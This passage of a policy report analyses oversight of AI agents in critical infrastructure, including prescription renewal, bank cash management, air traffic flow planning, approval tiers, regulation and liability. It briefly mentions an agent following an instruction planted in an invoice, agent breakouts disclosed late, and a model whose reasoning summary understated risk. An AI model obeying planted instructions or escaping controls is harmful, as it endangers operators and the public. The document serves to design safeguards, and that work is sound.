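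The size of the benefit is uncertain. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States happen because patients don't take their medicines as prescribed, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription. Nobody has shown that faster renewals would prevent the 37,500 deaths these figures imply, and some of those patients can't afford the drug. After about three months, the state reported that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

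At the pilot's present size, human review also takes little time. The 2,317 requests in nine months average between eight and nine a day. If a physician needs five minutes for each, reviewing them all takes about 42 minutes a day for the whole state. With a hundred times as many requests, review would take about 70 hours a day, or the full-time work of about nine physicians. Five minutes of a physician's time probably costs more than the $4 fee, so the company has a financial reason to reduce review long before the state runs out of physicians to do it.

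Expanding the service nationwide would also raise its harm rank to H4, because a faulty update could renew the same unsafe drug for thousands of patients before pharmacists noticed a pattern. Acting at H4 requires T4, which means two people must approve each renewal, so the service would save no staff time. Running separate regional versions and updating them one after another could keep the rank at H3.

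Who acts should depend on how much time is available. In an emergency, a nurse at the bedside needs the override because a delay of minutes could harm the patient. A patient with a week of tablets left can wait a day for a physician. For a patient with only one tablet left, an AI could authorise a short supply at once, and a physician could review the case before that supply ran out. The pilot's shortest renewal is 30 days, which is too long to take a drug such as apixaban without a review.

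## Payment settlement and air traffic coordination

A payment between two banks can usually wait an hour while somebody checks it, but the sender may never recover the money if the payment was a mistake. An air traffic controller who has turned an aircraft the wrong way can often turn it back, but the aircraft can't stop in mid-air while she decides. A safeguard that suits an agent in one of these sectors may therefore fail in the other.

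### When a payment becomes final

When a customer of one bank pays a customer of another, the two banks have to settle with each other. Many systems for small payments add up what the banks owe each other and transfer only the difference. For large payments, banks mostly use real-time gross settlement (RTGS) systems, such as Fedwire in the United States and CHAPS in the United Kingdom. These systems settle each payment separately throughout the day, and each settlement is final immediately (*A competitive multi-agent model of interbank payment systems*, 2007).

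Finality means nobody can undo a transfer. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Financial Stability Standards for Central Counterparties* (2012) defines final settlement as "irrevocable and unconditional". If a bank sends $50 million instead of $5 million, it can't cancel the payment and has to ask the other bank for a new payment of $45 million. The recipient may already have moved the money.

Because a settled payment is final, the receiving bank can immediately use the money to pay a third bank. If the first bank could cancel a payment that an agent made by mistake, the receiving bank might no longer be able to cover its own payment.

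Each bank needs enough money in its settlement account when it pays. It can borrow from the central bank against collateral, which ties up assets, or wait for other banks' payments and reuse that money. Every bank therefore has a reason to let the others pay first, and if too many wait, payments stop.

### Shopping agents and cash managers

An agent that buys groceries and an agent that manages a bank's cash both make payments, but they need very different rules. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) lists several products that let agents buy things for consumers over existing payment networks. According to *AgentBank* (2026), such an agent typically spends from a prefunded wallet, sometimes with spending rules. An agent with a $200 wallet can lose at most $200, so it acts within fixed limits on an H1 system and needs T2.

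This cap depends on keeping the wallets separate. *AgentBank* proposes pooling them, which it estimates would reduce idle money by 52% to 77%. But an agent with access to a pool could spend other agents' money unless the pool's operator enforced a separate limit for each agent. A faulty update from one supplier could also put $1 billion at risk if it reached five million $200 wallets.

A bank's cash manager decides how much liquidity (ready money) to obtain in the morning and which payments to send first during the day. An agent in this job could delay billions of dollars that other banks are waiting for. Payment Expert (2026) reports that the International Monetary Fund considers the use of agents in payments experimental but expects them to be able to manage liquidity and route cross-border payments.

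### An AI model as cash manager

Aldasoro and Desai (2025) tested how a general-purpose model would manage a bank's cash in a payment system. Their study, *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, is a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. They gave OpenAI's o3 model short descriptions of a bank's position and asked what it would do, running each of the three main scenarios ten times.

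| Scenario | Usual answer | Runs with that answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bank has $10. Two $1 payments are waiting, and an urgent $10 payment may come next. | Delay both | 10 of 10 |
| The bank has $10. Payments of $1 and $2 are waiting. It has a 90% chance of receiving $2 now and a 50% chance of an urgent $10 payment next. | Send only the $1 | 9 of 10 |
| The bank must decide how much liquidity to buy for three periods, given the costs of delay and the chances of incoming payments. | Buy $5 | 8 of 10 |

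The model's answers were consistent but not necessarily correct. In the first scenario, it still delayed both payments in all ten runs when the chance of an urgent payment was only 0.5%, and in seven of ten when it was 0.1%. Aldasoro and Desai see a clear precautionary motive. Whether this caution makes sense depends on the cost of delay, which the prompt didn't give. At 0.1%, the bank delays $2 for certain to avoid a one-in-1,000 chance of delaying $10. This is worthwhile only if delaying an urgent dollar costs more than 200 times as much as delaying an ordinary one.

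In the second scenario, sending $1 is a poor compromise. If the expected $2 doesn't arrive, the bank has too little left for the urgent payment whether it sent $1 (leaving $9) or $2 (leaving $8). If the money does arrive, either choice leaves at least $10, which is enough. Sending $2 would have settled twice as much at the same risk. Aldasoro and Desai also say that the choice was not fully optimal.

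The third answer looks right, but the reasoning behind it contains an error. The bank expects $5 in each of the first two periods, with a 99% chance each time, and has a 90% chance of having to make an urgent $10 payment in the second. The model's reasoning summary considers what happens if both incoming payments fail, and puts the probability of having to borrow at 0.00045. But with only $5 bought in advance, one missing payment is enough to leave the bank short. The probability is

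0.9 × (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 0.018

or 1.8%, which is 40 times the model's figure. Buying $5 is still cheaper than buying $10, but a manager who relied on the explanation would badly underestimate the risk.

The researchers also had ChatGPT's agent mode fill in an online form of similar questions on its own. One question described several $50 million transfers from a client who usually sends between $1 million and $5 million. The agent tended to refer such cases to a person. This is encouraging, but the agent had a strong hint because it was asked whether to process, defer, verify or flag the transfers, while in a real queue it would have to notice the problem itself.

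The working paper concludes that general-purpose models could automate routine cash management, but a few invented scenarios with one bank and no attacker are weak evidence for that. In the version published in the *Journal of Financial Market Infrastructures*, Aldasoro and Desai are more cautious and ask whether models can "assist with" the work.

Several banks using the same model could create a problem that a test with one bank cannot reveal. Suppose three banks each have $10 million, and each owes $2 million to the next in a ring. If all three pay, each still has $10 million. If each bank's agent holds its $2 million back in case an urgent payment comes up, as o3 did in the first scenario, nobody pays. Aldasoro and Desai list synchronised behaviour among the risks, and Payment Expert reports that the IMF gives a similar warning. Some settlement systems already use conventional software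 to find such rings and settle the payments together, but this helps only if the banks have submitted them.

### Valid credentials and false orders

In February 2016, thieves used Bangladesh Bank's credentials on SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. They ordered the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to transfer almost $1 billion from the Bangladeshi central bank's account. Five of the 35 instructions succeeded, moving $101 million to the Philippines and Sri Lanka. The New York bank blocked the other 30, worth $850 million, after a misspelling raised suspicion. By 2025, Bangladesh had recovered only about $15 million of the $81 million that went to the Philippines.

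The thieves who stole from Bangladesh Bank in 2016 used genuine credentials, so checking the credentials could not reveal that the bank had never ordered the payments. An AI agent that follows an instruction planted in an invoice creates the same problem, because its own bank has authorised it to send payments. A misspelled recipient name led another bank to question one of the 2016 transfers, but an AI agent would probably not make that mistake.

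The missing safeguard was a check on the payments that did not depend on the sender's login. A cap of $25 million a day would have kept at least three-quarters of the stolen $101 million in the account. A central bank sometimes has to move more than that, so staff would need a way to raise the cap after confirming the payments over a separate channel that agents should not be able to access.

### Limits under the broker's own control

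US brokers already have to enforce limits on automated orders. The market-access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, applies to trading in securities rather than payments, but its design would suit both. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a broker's controls must reject:

- orders that would take a customer or the broker over a pre-set credit or capital limit,
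- orders outside reasonable price or size limits, either individually or over a short period,
- orders that appear to be duplicates.

The first two resemble the limits on value, rate and cumulative change in the chlorine example. The third matters more for payments than for waterworks. An agent that gets no reply and tries again could easily send the same payment twice, whereas resending the same set point changes nothing.

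The rule also requires the broker to keep the controls under its "direct and exclusive control". A broker may delegate some regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker, but not the financial limits. A customer's trading program therefore can't loosen the limits that apply to it. The rule applies equally whether a person, a script or an AI agent produced the order, which makes it a good precedent. The broker decides the size of the limits, and its chief executive must certify the controls every year.

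Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost over $460 million in 2012 when its automated trading ran without working limits. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a technician failed to copy new software to one of eight servers. On 1 August, old code on that server started sending orders. Years earlier, engineers had moved the function that stopped it and had not retested the code. In 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades.

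Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop an order. The firm ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. If these had built up at an even rate, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second. The main monitoring screen depended on somebody watching it, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

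Staff also had no clear procedure for disconnecting the system. Before the market opened, 97 automated emails had pointed to the error, but nobody acted on them. Staff then tried to repair the system while it was still trading and removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which spread the fault. This is a good reason to disconnect a faulty agent before looking for the cause.

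Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The rule had been in force for about a year before Knight's failure but did not prevent it. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, lists more recent failures in its *Market Access Rule*, including firms relying on suppliers' controls without understanding them and letting a trading venue set their financial limits. A bank that bought an agent and its payment limits from the same supplier would risk repeating both mistakes.

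### Three ways to keep aircraft apart

Air traffic has three layers of protection, which work at very different speeds.

| Layer | What happens | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Flow planning | Traffic managers change departure times and routes so that no area gets too crowded | Hours or days |
| Separation | Controllers tell crews to turn, climb, descend or change speed | Minutes |
| Collision avoidance | Equipment on board tells the crew to climb or descend | Less than a minute |

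Controllers typically keep airliners at cruising altitude at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Two jets flying towards each other at 480 knots each close at 16 nautical miles a minute, so if they start 80 miles apart, they would meet in five minutes. That leaves much less time to correct a mistake in separation than one in flow planning, which can be corrected in about an hour.

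### AI in flow planning

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses AI in the slowest of these layers. In June 2026 it chose Air Space Intelligence to supply SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories). The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) explains that SMART analyses airline schedules, weather and airport capacity to predict congestion, and that the FAA wants to use it to coordinate schedules and routes before aircraft depart. SMART is meant to reduce delays rather than improve safety, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*.

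SMART appears to be a forecasting and planning tool, not an agent, and it only makes recommendations (A2). FAA specialists in Washington study its output and send recommendations to the national command centre in Virginia, which passes them to local facilities, where managers decide whether to follow them. MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports* quotes the FAA as saying that SMART cannot replace controllers or take control of an aircraft. Nick Daniels, president of the controllers' union, likewise says that "humans will separate airplanes" in AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September*.

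The FAA began using SMART around Washington on 21 September. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* that on 10 November the agency announced an expansion to all 22 en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports. By then, SMART had contributed to 180 reroutes, which on average shortened each flight by 10 minutes and cut its fuel use by almost 80 gallons. That is fewer than four reroutes a day and about 30 hours of flying time saved in total. These are the FAA's own figures, and they don't show whether a reroute made another area more crowded.

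More than two dozen members of Congress had asked the FAA in October to suspend SMART until it answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight. They also asked about a planned 90-day evaluation. If the evaluation began at launch, it would have run until 20 December, but the FAA announced the expansion 50 days after launch. Ryan notes that the announcement did not address the questions about testing and training. Outside scrutiny is more important because the FAA both runs US air traffic control and regulates aviation safety.

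Airlines have more experience with such tools. Alaska Airlines dispatchers use software from the same company to help plan flights. According to OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026), the dispatchers were sceptical at first, and outsiders doubt that a tool for one airline will work for the whole country. Local managers have time to examine four reroutes a day. If the expansion brings hundreds, they may accept SMART's recommendations without checking them, and SMART would in effect be acting (A3).

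### Europe's proposed rules

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, lists assistance to air traffic controllers among the AI applications already being explored. "Explored" can mean anything from a laboratory test to a trial in a control room, so the listing doesn't show how widely controllers use AI. The agency expects near-term changes to be gradual.

In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation (NPA 2025-07) in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal is the first of two steps. Bailey (2025) reported that the second, planned for 2026, would apply the proposal's general framework to individual areas of aviation. EASA still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal in September 2026, so air traffic control organisations can use it for planning but can't yet treat it as a settled rule.

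EASA also warns in its September paper that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask whether the human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. For SMART, this would mean checking whether local managers can still judge recommendations during a storm, when they have the most flights to reroute and the least time.

The FAA's statements about SMART are narrower. In them, the agency promises that people will review SMART's recommendations and keep aircraft separated, but it doesn't specify what evidence a more autonomous system would need.

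### Collision avoidance and Überlingen

Airliners carry a protection function called the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS). It sends radio signals to nearby aircraft and uses the replies to determine their distance and altitude. Roughly speaking, it divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time until the aircraft meet. Two jets 8 nautical miles apart and closing at 16 nautical miles a minute have 30 seconds. TCAS then instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend, and the two aircraft's units exchange signals so that their instructions don't conflict.

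TCAS doesn't depend on the controllers' radar or computers, so an agent on the ground can't switch it off by changing a setting in those systems. But TCAS and the controllers use the same altitude reports from aircraft, so a faulty altimeter could mislead both.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a DHL cargo jet were converging at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, who was working two positions alone, noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, instructed the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided, killing all 71 people on board.

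Maintenance had disabled part of the controller's warning system. It had also disabled the main telephone lines, so colleagues at another centre who saw the danger could not reach him. He didn't know what instructions the crews had received from TCAS, and the rules were not clear enough about which instruction to follow. Aviation authorities have since clarified that crews should follow TCAS even when a controller tells them to do something else.

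Both crews have to follow the same source so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. If they start at the same altitude and each moves at 1,500 feet a minute, they will be 1,500 feet apart after 30 seconds, whereas they would still be at the same altitude if both descended at that rate.

At Überlingen, a controller's ordinary instruction to descend defeated TCAS even though it was switched on. The action classes would miss this, because they treat disabling a protection function as A5 but an instruction to descend as A3. An agent on an electricity grid could similarly defeat a relay by reclosing a breaker every time the relay opens it. Operators therefore need an additional rule that a protection function's command overrides the agent's. Once TCAS has given an order, software on the ground should block any instruction from an agent to that aircraft. The software needs to receive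 the order automatically, since a crew's radio report may come too late.

### Eight actions in the matrix

The table assumes a bank large enough that other banks would run short of funds if it stopped paying for a day. That disruption is roughly comparable to a regional outage, so the bank ranks H3, one rank below the national settlement system. Flow planning also ranks H3, because controllers can see an area getting crowded and hold aircraft back before anyone is in danger. Separation ranks H4 because one wrong instruction can kill everyone on two airliners.

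| Action | Harm rank and class | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending how much liquidity to obtain | H3, A2 | T2 |
| Releasing queued payments within limits | H3, A3 | T3 |
| Changing the rule for which payments go first | H3, A4 | T4 |
| Switching off the hold on suspicious payments | H3, A5 | Prohibited |
| Recommending departure times and routes | H3, A2 | T2 |
| Setting departure times within limits | H3, A3 | T3 |
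| Telling an aircraft to turn, climb or descend | H4, A3 | T4 |
| Switching off collision avoidance | H4, A5 | Prohibited |

The harm ranks fit financial losses badly. H1 covers "cost and nuisance", which, read literally, would include the theft from Bangladesh Bank and Knight's loss of $460 million. A bank would need to add monetary thresholds, perhaps ranking any loss that could use up its capital as H3.

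The action classes also don't depend on a payment's size. Releasing $1,000 and releasing $100 million are both A3, and T3 allows an agent to do either without human approval if the envelope permits it. That is too lax for a payment that nobody can reverse. A bank should require T4 above a certain amount and apply that threshold to the total paid to each recipient per day, since an agent could otherwise split one large payment into many small ones.

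T4 works reasonably well for large payments because they can wait in a queue, but the queue has to clear before the settlement system closes. Suppose an operator cuts off a bank's agent two hours before closing time, with 600 payments waiting. If two employees examine each payment together for two minutes, they can get through only 60. The fallback should therefore be conventional software that releases small routine payments by fixed rules. Aldasoro and Desai note that banks already use such software. The two employees can then concentrate on the largest and most urgent payments.

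T4 is a poor fit for keeping aircraft separated. Two controllers might have time to approve a turn five minutes before a possible collision, but not 40 seconds before one. Approving it would also take their attention off other aircraft. It is safer for the agent to suggest a turn and for the controller to decide whether to give the instruction. Suggesting a turn is a recommendation at H4, which needs T3.

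Aircraft on the ground can wait for an outage to end, but those already in the air still need separation and can circle only as long as their fuel lasts. On the day SMART launched, a construction crew in New Jersey cut a fibre-optic line, and the FAA paused flights across the Northeast.

Removing an agent from air traffic control may therefore be dangerous even if the controllers are well trained. Suppose a controller can handle 20 aircraft at a time with an agent's suggestions but only 12 safely without them. Each aircraft spends 20 minutes in her area, so about one leaves every minute. If the agent fails and her colleagues immediately stop sending her new traffic, she will still have more than 12 aircraft for eight minutes. The limit on traffic should stay at 12 unless another controller can take over the extra aircraft immediately, but that limit gives up much of the capacity the agent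 was supposed to add.

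## Who sets the rules, who enforces them and what they cost

The FAA runs US air traffic control, so it can decide both how many aircraft a controller handles and what the controller's AI agent may do. Other infrastructure rarely has a single body with that much control. According to OpenMined, 80% of US infrastructure owners and operators are private companies, and they buy AI models from developers that infrastructure regulators generally don't supervise. As of December 2026, most government documents about AI agents in these systems are advisory.

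| Text | Who must follow it | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Developers and users of certain AI systems | Risk management, logs, human oversight | Law, not yet in effect |
| EU network-security directive (NIS2) | Larger operators in listed sectors | Access control, suppliers, incident reports | Law, through national legislation |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies | Defence of federal systems, optional help for operators | Binding on agencies only |
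| Joint guidance of December 2025 and May 2026 | Nobody | AI in OT; AI agents | Advice |
| US Homeland Security framework, 2024 | Nobody | Division of responsibilities | Advice |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Nobody, though six companies signed | Companies' internal controls and audits | Voluntary promise |
| Australia's addendum on agents | Nobody, though it is written for government agencies | Oversight, rollback, records | Guidance attached to an existing standard |

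Sector rules, such as NERC's for the North American grid, apply in addition.

### Europe's rules for safety components

The AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to be a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component performs a safety function, or endangers people or property if it fails. The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks and design it so that people can oversee it. The company that uses the system must assign that oversight to trained staff with the authority to act.

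This definition sorts agents differently from the action classes. One of the Act's examples is a system that monitors water pressure, which might only read and warn (A1 or A2). An agent that schedules pumps to save electricity acts on the plant (A3), but its owner could argue that it has no safety function. That would depend on whether its failure could endanger anyone, which is close to the distinction between H2 and H3.

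The Act's oversight duty is looser than T4. Staff must be able to understand the system's limits, override it and stop it, but they don't have to approve each action. The Act requires two people to verify a result only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, according to Leaseurope. A waterworks' agent would normally fall under the earlier date and an AI-controlled infusion pump under the later one. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment also gives the EU's AI Office a bigger role in enforcement.

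A supplier that changes its model every six months will release two or three more versions during the 16-month delay. The Act also generally exempts systems already on the market when the duties start, until their design changes significantly. Regulators will therefore have to decide whether replacing an agent's model is a significant change. It should count as one, because the agent's test record starts again with each new model.

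NIS2 already requires operators to control access, manage the risks from suppliers and send authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. Managers must approve the security measures and can be held liable for failures. These duties apply whatever software the operator uses, so they cover agents without mentioning them. But NIS2 doesn't specify what access control means for an agent, so two waterworks could both claim to comply, one with its agent at T1 and the other at T3.

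### American orders and promises

The US order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), required CISA to issue binding directives within 30 days for the computers of civilian federal agencies. Private grid companies don't have to follow these directives. Operators may join a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Developers may give the government early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities, but the order states that this does not authorise mandatory licensing. The order does not limit what an operator's own agent may do in a plant.

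Later federal steps have not filled this gap. The six companies that signed the White House Accord in September promised controls to stop their models from hacking or gaining unintended access to systems, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Such controls might prevent another breach like the one at Hugging Face, but they do not set an agent's permissions at a waterworks. RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks* mentions an August order that declared a national emergency over foreign-made grid equipment. The government is evidently willing to use emergency powers to protect the grid, but that order concerns hardware.

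In late November the White House announced a reorganisation of its cyber teams. EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring* reports that CISA has added more than 200 people in critical roles and expects to add over 400 more, but it mentions no new duties for operators. Potomac Local's *Virginia orders plans to address artificial intelligence cyber threats* (2026) reports that Virginia's governor has ordered a statewide plan against AI-related cyberattacks, with no deadline or budget.

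Advice can still affect what companies have to do. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) says the May guidance may influence regulators and industry standards, and suggests that companies consider it when they write contracts. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) says the Accord could shape expectations of reasonable conduct even for companies that didn't sign it. If an agent with unrestricted access caused a flood, a court might ask why the utility had ignored a published warning from six government agencies.

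### Australia's standard for government agents

Australia has added guidance on agents to its technical standard for AI in government agencies. Agencies should have a clearly accountable person, human oversight, records that auditors can check and a way to roll the system back, according to Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI*. The guidance also recommends overseeing agents centrally from "control towers" and securely decommissioning each agent along with its memory, tools and logs. When infrastructure operators decommission an agent, they should archive its logs, because investigators may need them long afterwards.

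The addendum is best-practice guidance, but the standard's existing requirements still apply to agents. This makes it more concrete than the American texts, though it covers a narrower group.

### Dependence in both directions

In a paper published on 3 December by the Carnegie Endowment, a US research institute, Pendleton and colleagues argue that infrastructure companies are adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. The comparison is a good argument for acting early. Many plants still have insecure old controllers because replacing them is disruptive. Pendleton and colleagues likewise expect that adding resilience measures to AI later could become prohibitively expensive.

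They contrast a bank, where a failed model might send an unneeded fraud alert, with a utility, where a failure might cut off power or water. But a bank's agent could also hold back billions of dollars in payments, so an operator should rank each system individually rather than by sector.

Pendleton and colleagues also worry about concentration. Their earlier work dealt with the few cloud companies that many services depend on, and they see the same pattern in AI. If 40 utilities use one model and it fails, all 40 have to switch to their fallbacks at once. A utility that planned to borrow staff from its neighbour couldn't, because the neighbour would need them too.

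AI in turn depends on infrastructure. Suppose a grid company uses an agent to plan how to restart the grid after a blackout, and the agent runs in a data centre with 24 hours of generator fuel. If the restart takes 30 hours, the operators lose the agent six hours before they finish, so they need to practise the restart without it. In *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky recommends mapping and stress-testing the systems AI depends on, which could reveal such circular dependencies beforehand.

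Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wants the US government to designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure. It expects this to improve coordination, information sharing and security research. Designation alone would not set rules for what an agent may do at a power plant.

### Who could hold each duty

The 2024 Homeland Security framework divides responsibilities among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and public bodies. It doesn't treat equipment vendors or insurers as separate groups, although both could help enforce access rules. The table shows a proposed division based on what each party knows.

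| Party | What it knows best | Duty it could hold |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How the model was trained, and where it has failed | Warn operators before changing the model and soon after finding a serious fault |
| Equipment vendor | How controllers handle commands | Supply separate read and write permissions, and keys that can be replaced |
| Operator | The plant, its staff and the agent's permissions | Rank the system, set the envelope, practise the fallback |
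| Regulator | Incidents at many companies | Set minimum safeguards and inspect them |
| Insurer | Claims, and customers' precautions | Charge less for safeguards that customers have demonstrated |

The vendor's duty to make keys replaceable has become more urgent. In December 2026, three US agencies said that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. The agencies see no immediate, widespread threat. But a controller may stay in service for 20 years, and an agent's signature can't be trusted if someone can forge it.

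Operators can rarely verify a model, because they usually access it over the internet and cannot inspect it. Even with a complete copy, their engineers couldn't predict the agent's behaviour as they can predict a programmable logic controller's. They can test the agent, but the developer may change the model before they have run enough trials.

The developer, by contrast, knows little about the site where its model is used. The same model may write emails for one customer and schedule pumps for another. The developer doesn't know, for example, that a particular tank serves a hospital, and the waterworks has good reasons not to share its network diagrams. Neither company can write a complete safety case alone. This supports the call for closer cooperation between developers and infrastructure providers made at a panel in Washington and reported in *AI Cybersecurity Risks Put Pressure on Next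 Congress to Establish Safeguards* (Keith, 2026).

In a contract, the developer could promise a fixed model version, test results and notice of serious faults within 24 hours, and the operator could agree to describe the task and report failures. Prompt notice matters because OpenAI and other companies took weeks or months to disclose several breakouts by their agents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The task force also discussed how infrastructure companies could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about threats was due to expire in December.

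The operator should be ultimately responsible for what its agent does to the plant, because it controls the agent's operating limits and can disconnect it. The developer should answer for faults it knew about and did not disclose. European law can put more of the burden on the operator. A waterworks that turns a general-purpose agent into a safety component may become the system's "provider" under the AI Act and take on the developer's duties, even though it knows little about how the model was made. The operator would be safer buying an agent whose developer has agreed to that use in writing.

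Insurers can encourage precautions, but towns that share an AI model are harder to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 200 towns, each with a 1% chance a year of a €1 million loss. It expects to pay €2 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will pay more than €6 million in fewer than one year in 200. If all the towns use the same model and the losses come from a shared fault, the expected annual cost is the same, but the insurer pays €200 million at once, on average once a century. An insurer might refuse to cover that risk, or require towns to install updates at different times.

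### What the safeguards cost

In 2021, before it proposed the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that compliance for an average high-risk system costing about €170,000 would cost the supplier €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. It estimated that human oversight would cost the user €5,000 to €8,000 a year.

Those estimates are too low for an agent that needs constant approval. At €40 an hour, €8,000 buys 200 hours, or less than four hours a week. Two people on duty around the clock work 17,520 hours a year, which costs about €700,000. A regional control room already has staff on duty, so T4 would take up only the time they spend on approvals. A company that had to hire people for this would probably decide the agent wasn't worth it.

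The cost of installation may matter more for a small utility. In an invented example, the T3 safeguards cost €60,000 to install and €10,000 a year to maintain, and the agent saves €15,000 a year in electricity. The utility would take 12 years to recover the installation cost. If several towns shared a design and installation fell to €20,000, it would take four years.

### Box-ticking and convenient ratings

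Critics could say that tiers will produce paperwork but little safety. ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* points out that a policy document shows that a company intends to govern AI but not that it can. SC Media's commentary *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later* warns that rigid checklists quickly go out of date.

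Inspectors can reduce the problem by asking for demonstrations. They could disconnect the agent on an ordinary day and see whether the crew keeps the tank full, or send a forbidden set point to the envelope and check that the envelope blocks it. A crew that rehearses for the first test still gains the skill the rule is meant to protect, which is running the plant without the agent.

Operators also have an incentive to rate their systems too low. An agent needs two people's approval to change the dosing program if the dosing system is rated H3, but none if it is rated H2. Suppose a low rating saves a company €100,000 a year and inspectors check one company in 20 each year. The fine would have to exceed €2 million to make cheating unprofitable on average. NIS2 allows fines of that size for larger companies, but a town's water customers would end up paying them. Fines could be smaller if inspections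 were more frequent. Regulators could also set minimum ratings based on facts that are hard to dispute, such as the number of people a plant supplies or the maximum amount of chemical its pump can deliver.

### Unapproved tools and slower defences

Strict rules may drive staff to tools their company hasn't approved. If an engineer has to wait three months for an agent that reads pump data, she may paste the data into an unapproved one on her phone. TechRadar's *How to build enterprise resilience in the face of growing AI risk* calls such use a significant risk for companies. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, argues that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are monitoring their plants. Lee heads Dragos, which sells such monitoring, but a company does need to know what is connected to its plant to enforce access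 tiers.

The lower tiers should be quick and easy to use, so that staff have less reason to use their own agents. An operator could offer a ready-made agent with T1 or T2 safeguards and a copy of the plant's data, available the same day. The operator should also let staff report unapproved tools without punishment, at least at first, because otherwise staff will hide them.

Delaying deployment also costs money. If an agent could save €200,000 a year, six months of shadow running costs the company €100,000 in lost savings. That is a reasonable price for evidence for most systems, but when an agent would prevent injuries, delay can hurt people. HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure* explains that essential industries used to plan, procure and test before deployment, but competition and operational demands now lead them to adopt AI faster. Testing costs less when it starts during procurement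 rather than after the company has paid for the agent.

Human approval is harder to reconcile with defence against fast attacks. CSET's *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* expects AI to improve the tools that detect and respond to cyber threats, and the OT Cyber Coalition wants US policy to support AI-enabled defences in OT. The model in Booz Allen's test took about 16 minutes to reach the factory's control zone. Two people who each need two minutes could approve cutting off an intruder in that time, but a faster attack could reach the zone before they finished.

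The matrix allows a good deal of automated defence. An agent may read network traffic under T2 even at H4. At H3, it may cut a supplier's remote connection without approval if engineers have put that action on its list. At H4, a conventional firewall rule can cut the connection in milliseconds if engineers have checked that the plant can run without it.

Patching is a weakness of the rules, because an agent can't change the software in an H4 controller and staff have to install each patch. If agents find 20 flaws a week and staff can test and install five patches, the backlog grows by 780 flaws a year. Agents could test patches on spare equipment and rank them by urgency, but someone would still have to decide which flaws to leave unpatched.

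### Small operators and different sectors

Many small operators cannot comply by themselves. According to Mayer Brown, the May guidance contains over 100 recommendations. At half a day each, one employee would need more than 50 working days to work through them. NIS2 generally does not apply to small companies, which saves them work but does not make the water they supply safer.

Governments can help by paying for shared services. The June order directs CISA to make security tools and services easier to get for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities (Greenberg Traurig, *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The order makes this subject to available funds. A regulator could also approve a standard package, with the envelope and broker already tested, so that a town has to check only its own limits. If even that is too expensive, the town can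 limit the agent to reading and advising.

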